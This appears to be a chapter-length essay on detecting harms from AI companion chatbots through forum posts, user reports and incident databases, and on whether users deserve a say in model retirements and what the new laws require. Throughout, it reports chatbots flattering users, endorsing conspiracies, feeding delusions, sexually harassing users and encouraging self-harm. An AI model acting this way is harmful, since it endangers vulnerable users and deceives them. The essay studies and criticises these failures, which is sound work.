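In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried to build something close to such a sensor for all kinds of AI harm. They sampled posts from across Reddit in May and June 2026 and picked the 1,000 subreddits where the largest share of posts described harm from AI. They then collected 5.7 million posts written in those subreddits between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, flagged 575,000 of them as describing a harm or a serious worry.

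The model derived the categories of harm from the posts, without a list from the researchers. It summarised each flagged post, extracted short phrases describing the problem and merged phrases that meant the same thing. It then organised the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The computation cost about $3,500, so a company could easily afford to repeat the analysis every month.

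User frustration was the largest category, at 45% of flagged posts, and many of these were routine complaints. Psychological distress made up 14%, or about 82,000 posts, most of which fell into four subcategories.

| Subcategory of psychological distress | Posts |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and existential distress about AI | 40,959 |
| Addiction, dependency and over-reliance | 19,100 |
| Grief when a companion ends or its character drifts | 8,477 |
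| Severe mental health crises and help with self-harm | 5,393 |

The grief posts made up about 1.5% of the flagged collection, and more than half appeared in r/CharacterAI, r/ChatGPTcomplaints and r/ChatGPT. Their number rose most sharply in August 2025 and February 2026, the two months in which OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Smaller rises followed Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s in October 2025 and its withdrawal of older chat models in April and May 2026. Rowe and colleagues started their search from users' own words, and it picked up this harm, which had no direct equivalent in any of the expert lists of AI risks they reviewed.

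The grief result is less impressive as a warning, though, because each of these rises followed a change that a company had made itself. OpenAI already knew that it had retired GPT-4o, but it could learn from the posts how badly some users had taken the news and what might have helped, such as notice or a copy of their chats.

The researchers also say the effects were visible in their data within days. But they ran the analysis in August 2026 and used posts from all 18 months to create the grief category. To show that the method would have raised an alarm in August 2025, they would have to build the categories only from earlier posts. They also chose the subreddits based on what people were posting in mid-2026, so a forum that mattered in early 2025 and then went quiet could be missing.

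### How much the filter missed

Rowe and colleagues checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts by hand. They reported a precision of 0.70 (the share of flagged posts that describe a harm) and a recall of 0.97 (the share of posts describing a harm that the filter flags). Those figures imply that 35 of the flagged posts and one of the unflagged posts described a harm.

| | Described a harm | Did not |
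|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 49 |

The recall figure, 35 out of 36, applies only to the sample, because flagged posts made up half of the sample but only a tenth of the collection. Each flagged post in the sample stands for about 11,500 posts in the collection, and each unflagged one for about 102,500. With those weights, the 35 correct flags represent roughly 400,000 posts and the single miss roughly 100,000, so recall for the whole collection is nearer 80%.

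Even that figure depends on a single missed post among the 50 unflagged posts the researchers read. If they had found none, the estimate would be 100%, and if they had found two, it would be 66%. A conventional confidence interval runs from about 40% to almost 100%. Reading 1,000 unflagged posts would narrow it to roughly 72% to 86%, if the filter missed posts at the same rate.

Scaled up, the 15 wrong flags correspond to about 170,000 wrongly flagged posts. The researchers accepted a high number of wrong flags because they expected the sorting step to remove irrelevant posts, but that step put fewer than 22,000 posts under "Other". Many of the remaining wrongly flagged posts may have been counted as minor frustrations. A separate check of the sorting found 89.2% of labels correct, but it covered only 129 assigned labels, about two for each of the 59 categories. That is too few to show how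 accurate the count of 8,477 grief posts is.

### Rare harms

These errors matter little for a common complaint, but they can hide a rare harm. Suppose one post in 10,000 describes a chatbot encouraging self-harm, so a collection of 5.7 million posts contains 570 of them. A filter that worked about as well as Google's general one, catching 80% of real cases and wrongly flagging 3.3% of everything else, would find 456 real posts and raise about 188,000 false alarms, more than 400 for each real post.

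Watching for a rise in flagged posts would not solve the problem. Over 18 months, the filter would flag about 2,400 irrelevant posts and six real ones a week. If the harm became ten times as common, the weekly total would go up by about 53, roughly as much as it would vary by chance.

A harm this rare in percentage terms can still affect many people. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether AI-related psychosis is a distinct condition, calculates that OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania came to about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week.

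For the worst harms, reading individual posts is more promising than counting them. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI and mental health, includes one from a person who used Character.AI during psychotic episodes. The bot fed their delusions and told them to hurt themselves and isolate, and they did not know how to stop. A company can investigate a post like that without waiting for a trend. It can also search its own logs for similar conversations, which outside researchers cannot do. For this purpose, a filter that passed a few dozen likely cases a week to trained staff would be more useful than one that accurately tracked how common such posts were.

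### How early the warnings came

Four harms can be dated well enough for a rough comparison. The table gives the earliest known dates, but older posts may well exist.

| Harm | User posts | Press report | Company response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive flattery by GPT-4o | 18 April 2025 | 21 April 2025 | Acknowledged by 27 April 2025; rolled back by 29 April |
| Delusions linked to ChatGPT | Late April 2025 | 4 May 2025 | Statement to the press in June 2025; failures acknowledged in August |
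| Sexual harassment by Replika | Before January 2023 | January 2023 | Erotic roleplay removed in February 2023, after a regulator's order |
| Encouragement of self-harm by Replika | 2021 or earlier | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's withdrawal of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best example of users' posts leading to a quick change. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how complaints spread after the update. Some were about annoying praise and worse answers, but users also showed the chatbot endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release, and enough people posted about it that the company withdrew the update.

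The dates make this look like a less impressive case of early detection, because users complained early but OpenAI acted only once the problem was obvious. The two oldest posts that Dai, Raji and colleagues link to are from 18 and 19 April, going by the timestamps in X's post numbers. Ars Technica, a technology news site, reported on 21 April that users were tired of ChatGPT's relentless positivity. According to OpenAI, the update it later withdrew went out on 24 and 25 April, so users had been complaining about flattery for about a week when OpenAI made it worse. When Sam Altman acknowledged the problem on 27 April, he blamed the last couple of updates, not just the latest one.

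Reports of delusions appeared at almost the same time but got a much slower response. In late April, a woman wrote on r/ChatGPT that her partner believed the chatbot was giving him the answers to the universe, and others replied with similar stories. Rolling Stone reported on the thread about a week later, on 4 May, and the New York Times published a long investigation on 13 June, which included a statement from OpenAI. In August, more than three months after the thread, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

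Dai, Raji and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. OpenAI could fix the sudden flattery by restoring the previous version, but the delusions had developed over weeks of conversation and had no such fix. They also speculate that likes and reposts on X showed at once how many people had the same complaint. Reddit threads and magazine articles describe individual cases, which a company can more easily treat as exceptions. The first explanation seems sufficient, but the second is a reason for anyone collecting forum reports to show how many people describe the same thing.

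Both of these warnings came from X and general forums rather than from companion communities in the strict sense, and the best-known post about delusions was by a user's partner. The forum threads appeared before journalists covered the problem, but some of the cases they described had already been going on for weeks.

Replika offers a better test of companion communities, with discouraging results. The user whom Replika told to cut themselves with a razor posted about it in 2021 or earlier, but the study that found the post, which covered 2017 to 2021, came out in late 2022. In January 2023, Vice reported that users were complaining of sexual harassment by the app, and the later analysis of Replika reviews found hundreds of relevant complaints. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found both harassment and encouragement of self-harm in conversations that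 users had posted on r/replika. Users did react to these harms on the product's own forum, but the change that did most to stop sexual messages came only after the Italian regulator's order.

### Three years of r/ChatGPT

The cases above all start from a known harm and look backwards. Jessica Dai, who led the work on individual reporting, has also studied what someone could have learned from a forum without knowing what to look for. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from December 2022 to November 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic without a preset list, and the researchers tracked how often each topic came up.

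Questions about basic use became less common as people got used to ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support and about becoming attached to it began to increase soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. A test showed that one method of monitoring posts as they arrive would have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the flattery scandal.

This is good evidence that a forum can reveal a change in how people use a product, but weaker evidence that the forum would have revealed a harm, because someone who posts about confiding in ChatGPT may be delighted with it. A developer who saw the graph in October 2024 would have had a reason to investigate but no reason yet to change anything. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, had already mentioned testers who seemed to be forming a bond with the model and called for further study. The timing also does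 not prove that GPT-4o caused the rise, because the researchers' main analysis allowed a trend to change direction only at one of twelve OpenAI releases.

Their website now updates the results daily, which makes a fairer test possible. The researchers could publish, in advance, how large a rise would count as an alarm. After a year or two, they could compare the dates of the alarms with when companies and journalists first mentioned each problem, and count the false alarms.

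### Harms that users enjoy

Members complain about companion behaviour they dislike, so they may not report harmful behaviour they enjoy. Someone whose companion agrees with everything they say, or tells them they need nobody else, may post about how happy they are.

The Google study shows signs of this gap. The phrases the model extracted from posts included "sycophancy and excessive agreement", but none of the 47 subcategories is for flattery. The definitions of dependency and severe crises mention emotional validation, but only as a cause. Grief at losing a companion, by contrast, has its own subcategory.

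Users did complain about flattery in April 2025, so the objection does not always hold. But that flattery was sudden, affected nearly everyone and was easy to mock. People shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising ideas they knew were ridiculous. They are much less likely to complain when it praises an idea they believe in. Dai, Raji and colleagues similarly argue that social media in general draws attention to funny or shocking problems and can miss undramatic ones that affect a few people.

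According to OpenAI's own account of the episode, published in May 2025, users in small trials before release had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI also thought that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened its defences against flattery, a problem that another kind of user feedback exposed.

A company that measured harm by counting complaints could make its product worse. Few users object when a companion becomes a little more flattering, but many post about their grief when the flattery is removed. Their complaints are sincere, and some of the distress is severe, but counting them would always favour keeping the flattery.

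Dependence can also go unreported as it becomes normal. Dai, Garcia and colleagues point out that people post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Someone who has talked to a companion for four hours every night for two years may not find it worth posting about. A fall in posts about dependence could mean that fewer people are dependent or just that users have lost interest in the subject.

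Replies may partly fill the gap. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) found that many Reddit users described relief from isolation and mental overload when they used ChatGPT for emotional support, while commenters warned that relying on it could isolate people further. In threads like these, the warning comes from someone other than the person at risk. Rowe and colleagues left out all comments because their data included only some of them, so their method would miss these warnings. Adding comments would help in general forums, but less so in a community whose rules and norms keep such criticism out.

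### What drug regulators learned

The closest precedent is in drug safety. Regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and in the 2010s many hoped that social media would reveal problems sooner. WEB-RADR, a European project involving regulators, drug companies and universities, tested whether it would from 2014 to 2017.

Caster and colleagues published one of the project's main results in 2018. They tested whether standard statistical methods would have distinguished real side effects from unrelated combinations of drug and symptom, using either 4.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts or VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of individual reports. The test included 200 real side effects that had each become a recognised safety concern on a known date.

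| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell real side effects from others (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Side effects detected before the known date, at best | 31 of 200 (16%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |

Monitoring social media did no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that general monitoring of Twitter and Facebook should not come at the expense of other safety work, although they saw some value in monitoring narrower subjects such as drug misuse and use during pregnancy.

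The result may not carry over to AI companions. People talk about chatbots online much more readily than about blood pressure pills. They can also post the chatbot's exact words, which are better evidence than a guess that a tablet caused a headache, though screenshots can be faked. Language models analyze posts far better than the software of the 2010s did. And a chatbot developer has no equivalent of VigiBase, so forums would not be competing with an established source.

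WEB-RADR had a list of known problems, with dates, to score its method against. Research on companions lacks such a list. One for chatbots could include the April 2025 update and the Replika complaints among its first entries. It should also include changes with no known harm, since otherwise a method that raises an alarm after every update would get a perfect score.

### Inviting people to report

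VigiBase did better partly because people submitted its reports deliberately. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose collecting deliberate reports about AI too, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular system, including users' relatives, could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, having decided in advance which ones should lead to action. To the researchers' knowledge, no public system like this is in mainstream use for AI.

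The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States is one model for collecting reports about AI companions. A single report proves little, because people fall ill after vaccination for many reasons, so the system's administrators look for illnesses that people report more often than expected. After COVID-19 vaccines were introduced, for example, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Analysis of the reports later showed that the increased risk was mainly in younger men. Reports about companions could similarly show that a problem was limited to one AI model, or to people who had turned on a memory feature.

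The reports need to be combined to reveal shared problems. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found patterns across these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns. A developer that answers every upset user individually could likewise miss what their complaints have in common.

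A developer that runs the reporting system can match reports to its updates and fix the product, but it can also ignore or conceal the results. An outside organisation can publish what it finds, but it cannot see inside the product and may run out of money.

The Human Line Project has already run something close to a small early-warning system. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it used its website to collect accounts of harm from users and people close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the 185 accounts with enough detail, 95 of them first-hand. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20%.

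The accounts show why relatives should be able to report. Loss of insight, or not recognising one's beliefs as symptoms, appeared in 60% of second-hand accounts and 22% of first-hand ones. Social isolation appeared in 84% of second-hand accounts and 31% of first-hand ones. All four deaths by suicide were necessarily reported second-hand. Morrin and colleagues note that relatives may also be reporting more severe cases, which would explain some of the difference. Either way, a forum made up only of users would probably miss many of the worst delusions.

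The form opened three months after the first press reports, too late to serve as an early warning. Most of the 86 accounts that gave a start date for the harm placed it between April and September 2025. That timing fits the flattering update and the introduction of memory across chats, both in April, but it could also reflect growing use. People whose problems began late in 2025 also had less time to submit an account. Morrin and colleagues reasonably describe their results as preliminary signal detection. If the form had been running since 2024, a sudden increase might have been obvious by May 2025.

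Invited reports suffer from selection bias just as scraped posts do, and there is no count of everyone who used the product. An open form is also easy to flood. Campaigners who want GPT-4o back could send in thousands of sincere reports that its successors had harmed them, and the total would reflect how well organised they were more than how many people had suffered. Asking for a transcript and counting people instead of reports would help. One advantage of invited reports is that people submit them for this purpose, whereas forum members have not agreed to let a company monitor them.

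### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents are the main existing alternative to online communities as a source of early warnings. According to Rowe and colleagues, the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,600 reports, which people submit from news and other sources. The OECD's monitor has used language models to find over 17,000 incidents in the international press. Both depend largely on journalists, so they tend to record a harm after it has made the news.

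Incident databases also record only a tiny part of what happens. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, in conversations with Americans. They found two individual cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and six for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures, they estimated that the real number of such conversations was 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

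Part of the gap exists because the databases mostly record deaths and injuries, while the estimate also counts inadequate replies. The estimate is also probably too high. It applies the failure rate from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations to all conversations about suicide, and it assumes that other companies' chatbots perform like ChatGPT.

A raw count of bad responses or forum posts depends on how many people use a product, how often it harms them and how likely anyone is to report it. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which people sought support over suicide or self-harm had tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. On their figures, the number of bad responses rose even though the chance of one fell from 60% to about 33%. Similarly, if posts on r/CharacterAI about dependence double in a year, interpreting the increase requires knowing whether the number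 of users doubled too.

New laws will produce some official reports, but few about AI companions. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, within ten days if someone has died. California's law covers only the largest developers and catastrophic harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident concerns harm that has already happened, and that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect these reports systematically.

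Automated monitoring will not catch everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were technical incidents, which should be easier for software to detect than a user's growing isolation.

Companion communities could be most useful for detecting near misses. If a chatbot tells a user to hurt themselves, and the user closes the app and complains on Reddit, that post may be the only public record of the incident, because nobody has died, journalists are unlikely to look into it and no law requires a report.

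## Communities as stakeholders

A developer that treats companion users as stakeholders has to give their interests and views some weight when it decides what to change. This goes further than learning from community members' complaints, which a developer can do without asking members what they want done.

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman popularised the term "stakeholder" in *Strategic Management* (1984), defining it as anyone who can affect an organisation's pursuit of its aims or is affected by it. A company has a practical reason to listen to people who can damage it, such as subscribers who threaten to cancel, and a moral reason to consider people it can damage, even if they have no power over it. The case for listening to companion users is mainly moral, since there are rarely enough of them to compel a large company to act.

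A developer's stakeholders can include people who are not its customers, such as a mother whose son became delusional while using its chatbot. Customers are owed what the contract promises and perhaps a refund. Research subjects are owed protection, and usually a choice about taking part, but no say in how the results are used. A lobby is an organised group that presses for a particular outcome, and it may speak for only some of the people affected. The #keep4o movement, a lobby in this sense, complained in a press release that OpenAI saw its customers "not as stakeholders, but as laboratory subjects".

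### Notice, a hearing or a share in the decision

The argument for giving companion users a say starts from the claims that the developer's decisions seriously affect them, that they know things the developer does not, and that they cannot easily leave.

The first claim has good evidence behind it, at least for strongly attached people. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study found changes by AI companies more disruptive to their relationships than community norms, the people around them or public opinion. One user whom Eom and colleagues interviewed said that losing GPT-4o felt like having the companion "ripped out of my arms".

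The second claim is also sound, but communities and developers each know things the other does not. A developer's logs show that a safety message appeared, but not how it felt to receive it. Some of Eom and colleagues' participants said that safety features had marked them as risky or made a sensitive conversation feel like a punishment. Wu similarly argues that a new model can succeed technically without replacing what people had built around the old one, which only those people can report. But the developer can estimate how often conversations across the whole service turn to suicide, which no forum member can do.

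Some users find it harder to leave a platform than others do. Participants who were less attached to a particular platform told Eom and colleagues that they might switch if something went wrong, especially if they could take their conversation history with them. A developer that offers a complete export makes leaving easier, which weakens the argument that users should have a say because leaving is hard.

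Even if all three claims are true, what they justify depends on what else is added.

| What users would be owed | What the developer would do | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell users what will change and when, early enough to prepare | The change affects them seriously, and a warning costs little |
| A hearing | Ask for their views while the decision is still open, and answer them | They know something that could improve the decision, or it is unfair to impose a serious loss on people without hearing them |
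| A share in the decision | Give them votes or a veto | Their claim is strong enough to bind the company, someone can legitimately represent them, and other people would not bear the risk |

Advance notice of a companion's withdrawal is the easiest to justify. A landlord who ends a tenancy has to warn the tenant, even if the tenant is wrong about other things and has no vote on what happens to the building. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerability to "product sunsetting" (withdrawal by the company) among the traits that can make a companion harmful. Users can suffer this harm whether or not the companion was good for them. The main exception is an emergency in which running the model for two more weeks would endanger people.

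Justifying a hearing also requires either the second claim or a principle of fairness. For the hearing to be real, the decision must still be open. If the company has already scheduled a model's retirement, asking users for comments may improve the farewell, but it doesn't give them a hearing on whether to retire the model.

Giving users a share in deciding whether to keep a model running is much harder to justify. They have a weaker claim to control the decision because they would not have to answer for the consequences, particularly when some of those fall on others. Families sue the developer, not the users who voted to keep the model. Users who would find it hard to leave have a stronger claim, but a company could address most of that difficulty by letting them export their data and giving them a long transition. The case for votes or a veto would be stronger for a service that exists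 only for companionship, and whose users have no comparable alternative, than for one model among several in ChatGPT.

### Who speaks for users, and what they want

The first nine days of #keep4o protest posts on X came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Such small numbers are a serious objection to counting forum posts as votes. They matter much less when deciding whether to give users notice or a hearing, because users can have something important to say even if they aren't typical.

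When a developer does need to know what users in general want, it can draw a random sample from its own accounts. It would have to sample the affected group separately, because if 0.1% of users choose a model each day, a simple random sample of 1,000 users would contain about one of them. An open invitation is a poor substitute for sampling accounts. Lee and colleagues received 502 responses to a survey that offered a $4 gift card, but kept only 43 after removing spam and low-quality answers. A developer could avoid many such responses by inviting real account holders.

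A second difficulty is that the product may have shaped what its users want. Someone who talks to a flattering chatbot for a year may come to prefer flattery. Knox and colleagues distinguish first-order agency, getting what one wants now, from second-order agency, which concerns what one wants to want. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit serves their first-order agency at the expense of their second-order agency. A companion user who asks for the old model back may likewise be asking for something they wish they didn't want.

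But friends, families and partners also shape what people want, and few people would disregard someone's wishes for that reason. Eom and colleagues found that the companion users they studied often understood the risks of dependence, sycophancy and lost privacy but continued because they valued the relationship. Many smokers also understand the risks and continue because they value smoking, so awareness alone does not settle whether a preference deserves weight.

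A better approach is to separate the two kinds of preference by asking whether users would choose the same model again after a month with a less flattering one, whether they want to be using it as much a year from now, and what former users say about it. If the answers support the preference, they are reasonable evidence that the model is good for the person. Even if they don't, the developer has a reason to withdraw the model gently, because the distress of losing it is still real.

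Companies can also shape users' preferences to suit themselves. The #keep4o press release alleges that, after announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI instructed the model to present the move to a newer model as positive and safe. If so, users who asked their companion about its retirement would have heard the company's position from a companion they trusted. A developer that wants to know what users think of a decision should not have the product promote that decision while it is asking them.

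The forums also leave some people out. Eom and colleagues acknowledge that the users they interviewed will want different things from users who left after severe harm and from third parties affected by someone else's dependence. Minors are a particularly hard case because what they want may conflict with what is good for them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* describes Character.AI's ban on under-18s as much needed, yet several users called it "absolute hell". Bereaved parents may want the developer to withdraw a model that its current users are begging to keep.

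This is a reason to consult more groups rather than none. Former users could speak through recovery forums, and people who have experienced delusions could speak through the Human Line Project, as could their relatives. Teenagers could speak for themselves, with clinicians and parents helping to represent them. The number of places each group gets should not depend on how much it posts, because that would always put people whom a product has driven away at a disadvantage.

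Current users also disagree with each other. When ByteDance removed user-made characters from Doubao in July 2026, some Doubao users left bad reviews of its sister app, Maoxiang, to pressure the company. Maoxiang users objected that this would harm people who had their own companions there and had played no part in the decision. Yuan and colleagues, who studied posts on rednote, also found people calling those who moved to Maoxiang "traitors". A single representative of "the community" could not have spoken for both sides.

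Finally, a company might consult users only to improve its image. OpenAI, for example, justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that users' feedback had shaped its newer models. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it, because OpenAI did not publish what it had asked, what people answered or which requests it turned down. One participant in Eom and colleagues' study suspected that talk of protecting users was a cover for cutting costs. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that he hoped GPT-4o "dies soon", and Wu cites this post among the causes of distrust.

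A company can make a sham consultation harder to run and easier to detect by committing to publish the options before deciding, say which are really open, release a summary of the responses and explain its choice. If several consultations in a row changed nothing, users would have reason to stop taking part.

### A model that helps many and endangers a few

Suppose 800,000 adults use an older model as a companion, and most of its devoted users say it helps them. A good study finds that over a year, three in 1,000 of its users have a mental health crisis serious enough to need emergency care, compared with two in 1,000 among similar people using a safer model. The older model therefore causes one extra crisis per 1,000 users, or 800 a year.

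If asked, a large majority of users would probably favour keeping the model, but their answers would provide almost no information about the risk. A random panel of 100 users would have only about a one in ten chance of including anyone who would later have one of the extra crises the model caused. Even afterwards, nobody could identify those people, because two thirds of the 2,400 users who had a crisis would have had one anyway. A user who recovered might sincerely credit the companion with helping them through a crisis it had caused.

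Knox and colleagues' definition of harm is some help. They count a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. If the safer model gives users nearly all the same help, the 800 crises result from a design choice, and the case for retiring the older model is strong. If many people find the safer model useless, the choice is harder, and the definition does not settle it because Knox and colleagues deliberately do not weigh harm to some people against benefits to others.

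Drug regulators have faced a similar decision. In 2005, the makers of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, withdrew it after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Yousry and colleagues (2006) estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment. Patients told a US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee that they wanted the drug back and would accept the risk. In June 2006, the agency allowed it back on the market, but only for patients enrolled in a programme that monitored them for the infection.

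The regulator listened seriously to patients but made the decision itself, which seems right for the companion model too. But the evidence for natalizumab was stronger. Randomised trials had shown that it reduced relapses, while the evidence for the companion's benefits comes from devoted users' accounts. Patients could also learn the warning signs and tell a doctor, but a person who is becoming delusional may be the last to notice. Their family, who never agreed to the risk, may have to deal with the consequences.

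Users could still change the outcome by explaining how to retire the model. If switching it off overnight pushed two in every 1,000 users into a crisis, or 1,600 people, it would take two years of avoided crises to offset the harm. If notice, exports and support cut that number to 400, it would take six months. Developers have little idea what these numbers are, and people who have been through a retirement are among the best placed to suggest how to lower them.

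On balance, the developer should retire the model if a safer one provides most of the same help, and give users notice and support. Otherwise, the developer could keep the old model for adults who have read a plain statement of the risk, while monitoring for signs of crisis and testing whether the benefits are real. Even if most users were devoted to the old model, that would not be enough to justify keeping it without these safeguards.

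### What developers have offered so far

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked the ways that authorities involve the public. The lowest level is manipulation, where officials use participation to win support. Informing and consulting people are in the middle, and she considered both tokenism if people had no assurance that anyone would act on their views. The highest levels are shared and full control. Developers of AI companions have mostly informed users without consulting them or sharing control.

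Companion users have received less notice of a model's retirement than business customers. OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o. According to the #keep4o press release, OpenAI had told software developers on 28 November 2025 that it would withdraw one version of the model from its API on 16 February 2026, 80 days later. Wu cites software research that recommends this kind of transition, in which a company warns the people who depend on a component and tells them what to use instead before removing it. OpenAI may have reasoned that a subscriber can pick another model in seconds while a business has to rewrite code, but that reasoning is wrong for someone whose companion depends on the model.

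In its retirement notice, OpenAI promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when", but it did not commit to a minimum notice period or to asking users first. Campaigners say that Sam Altman told a livestream audience on 29 October 2025 that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. Plans can change in good faith within three months, so a fixed minimum notice period would be more useful to users than a statement of intent.

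Luka and OpenAI let users keep using old versions only after users protested. Anthropic's standing commitments go further. It has promised to preserve the weights of its released models, and in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) it said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it expressed, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model, and Anthropic published a support page in response. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers.

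Anthropic's commitments include a procedure for asking a model about its retirement, but none for asking its users. The support page that resulted was sensible, but users could also have suggested it and explained what it should include.

Developers have been more willing to consult experts. In October 2025, OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight researchers and clinicians advise the company on healthy use of AI. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. Expert advice can evidently influence the company, since advisers were among those who objected to ChatGPT's erotic mode before OpenAI shelved it. None of the eight joined to represent companion users or bereaved families.

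Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The principles covered the chatbot's general behaviour, and participants were not chosen for having an AI companion. No major developer appears to have given companion users a formal role in decisions about updates or retirements, such as seats on an advisory body or a panel the developer must consult.

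Individual complaints are not much of a substitute. One of Eom and colleagues' participants reported filing a disability rights complaint against OpenAI and said they had still heard nothing after more than a month. Another said that a Replika moderator sent them a "wall of legalese" and suggested they had probably tried to jailbreak the app. Eom and colleagues recommend that users be able to appeal against safety measures that disrupt a relationship, and that they help design such measures. This would at least show companies which complaints recur.

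### What the law requires

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. California's first such law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and centred on disclosure and safety protocols (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address many of the same issues but give users some additional rights. The table compares the state laws with the Chinese rules described in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

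| Duty | Twelve US state laws | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to AI | All twelve | Yes |
| Respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | All twelve, by referring users to crisis services | Yes, including contacting a guardian or emergency contact |
| Give minors extra protection | Ten of the twelve | Yes, including a ban on virtual partners and relatives |
| Give notice before closing a service | Not a common requirement | Yes, where possible |
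| Let users copy their chat history | Not a common requirement | Yes |
| Provide a complaints channel with deadlines | Not a common requirement | Yes |
| Consult users before a major change | Not a common requirement | No such duty in the guide |

American legislators have generally concentrated on what a chatbot might do to a user, especially a young one, during a conversation. They have paid much less attention to what happens when the company ends the relationship, although individual state laws may contain duties that Tobey and colleagues did not count as common to the group.

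The newest state laws continue in that direction. California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The governor signed it as one of a set of bills that also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Developers will also have to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

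New York had been one of two states without extra protection for minors. On 28 October, its governor signed a law banning a dozen "unsafe" features, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, in chatbots that talk to under-18s. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that violations could lead to damages, closure of the chatbot and destruction of data. The law also requires companies to offer a way of proving age without government identification and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. That should reassure some adults who refuse to identify themselves to a companion service.

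These laws are meant to protect children, but they also affect adults who use AI companions. An adult in California who won't prove their age may get the minors' version of a chatbot, and if a court closes a service in New York, every user loses a companion. Legislators have good reasons to accept these drawbacks, but they would understand them better if they had heard from the users affected.

Legislators have mostly heard from bereaved families. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* describes lawmakers listening to parents of teenagers who died by suicide after talking to companion chatbots. It mentions no testimony from companion users, though some may have testified. Stigma gives users a strong reason to avoid public hearings, where they would have to give their names. Contented users therefore seem to be heard mainly in the forums, where bereaved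 families lack a voice.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for public comment in December 2025, as Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025) reported. The consultation closed on 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology rules. Anyone could respond, but it is unclear how many companion users did or whether their comments changed anything. Many may not have realised that they would lose their companions because of the rules, since the platforms did not announce the removals until the summer.

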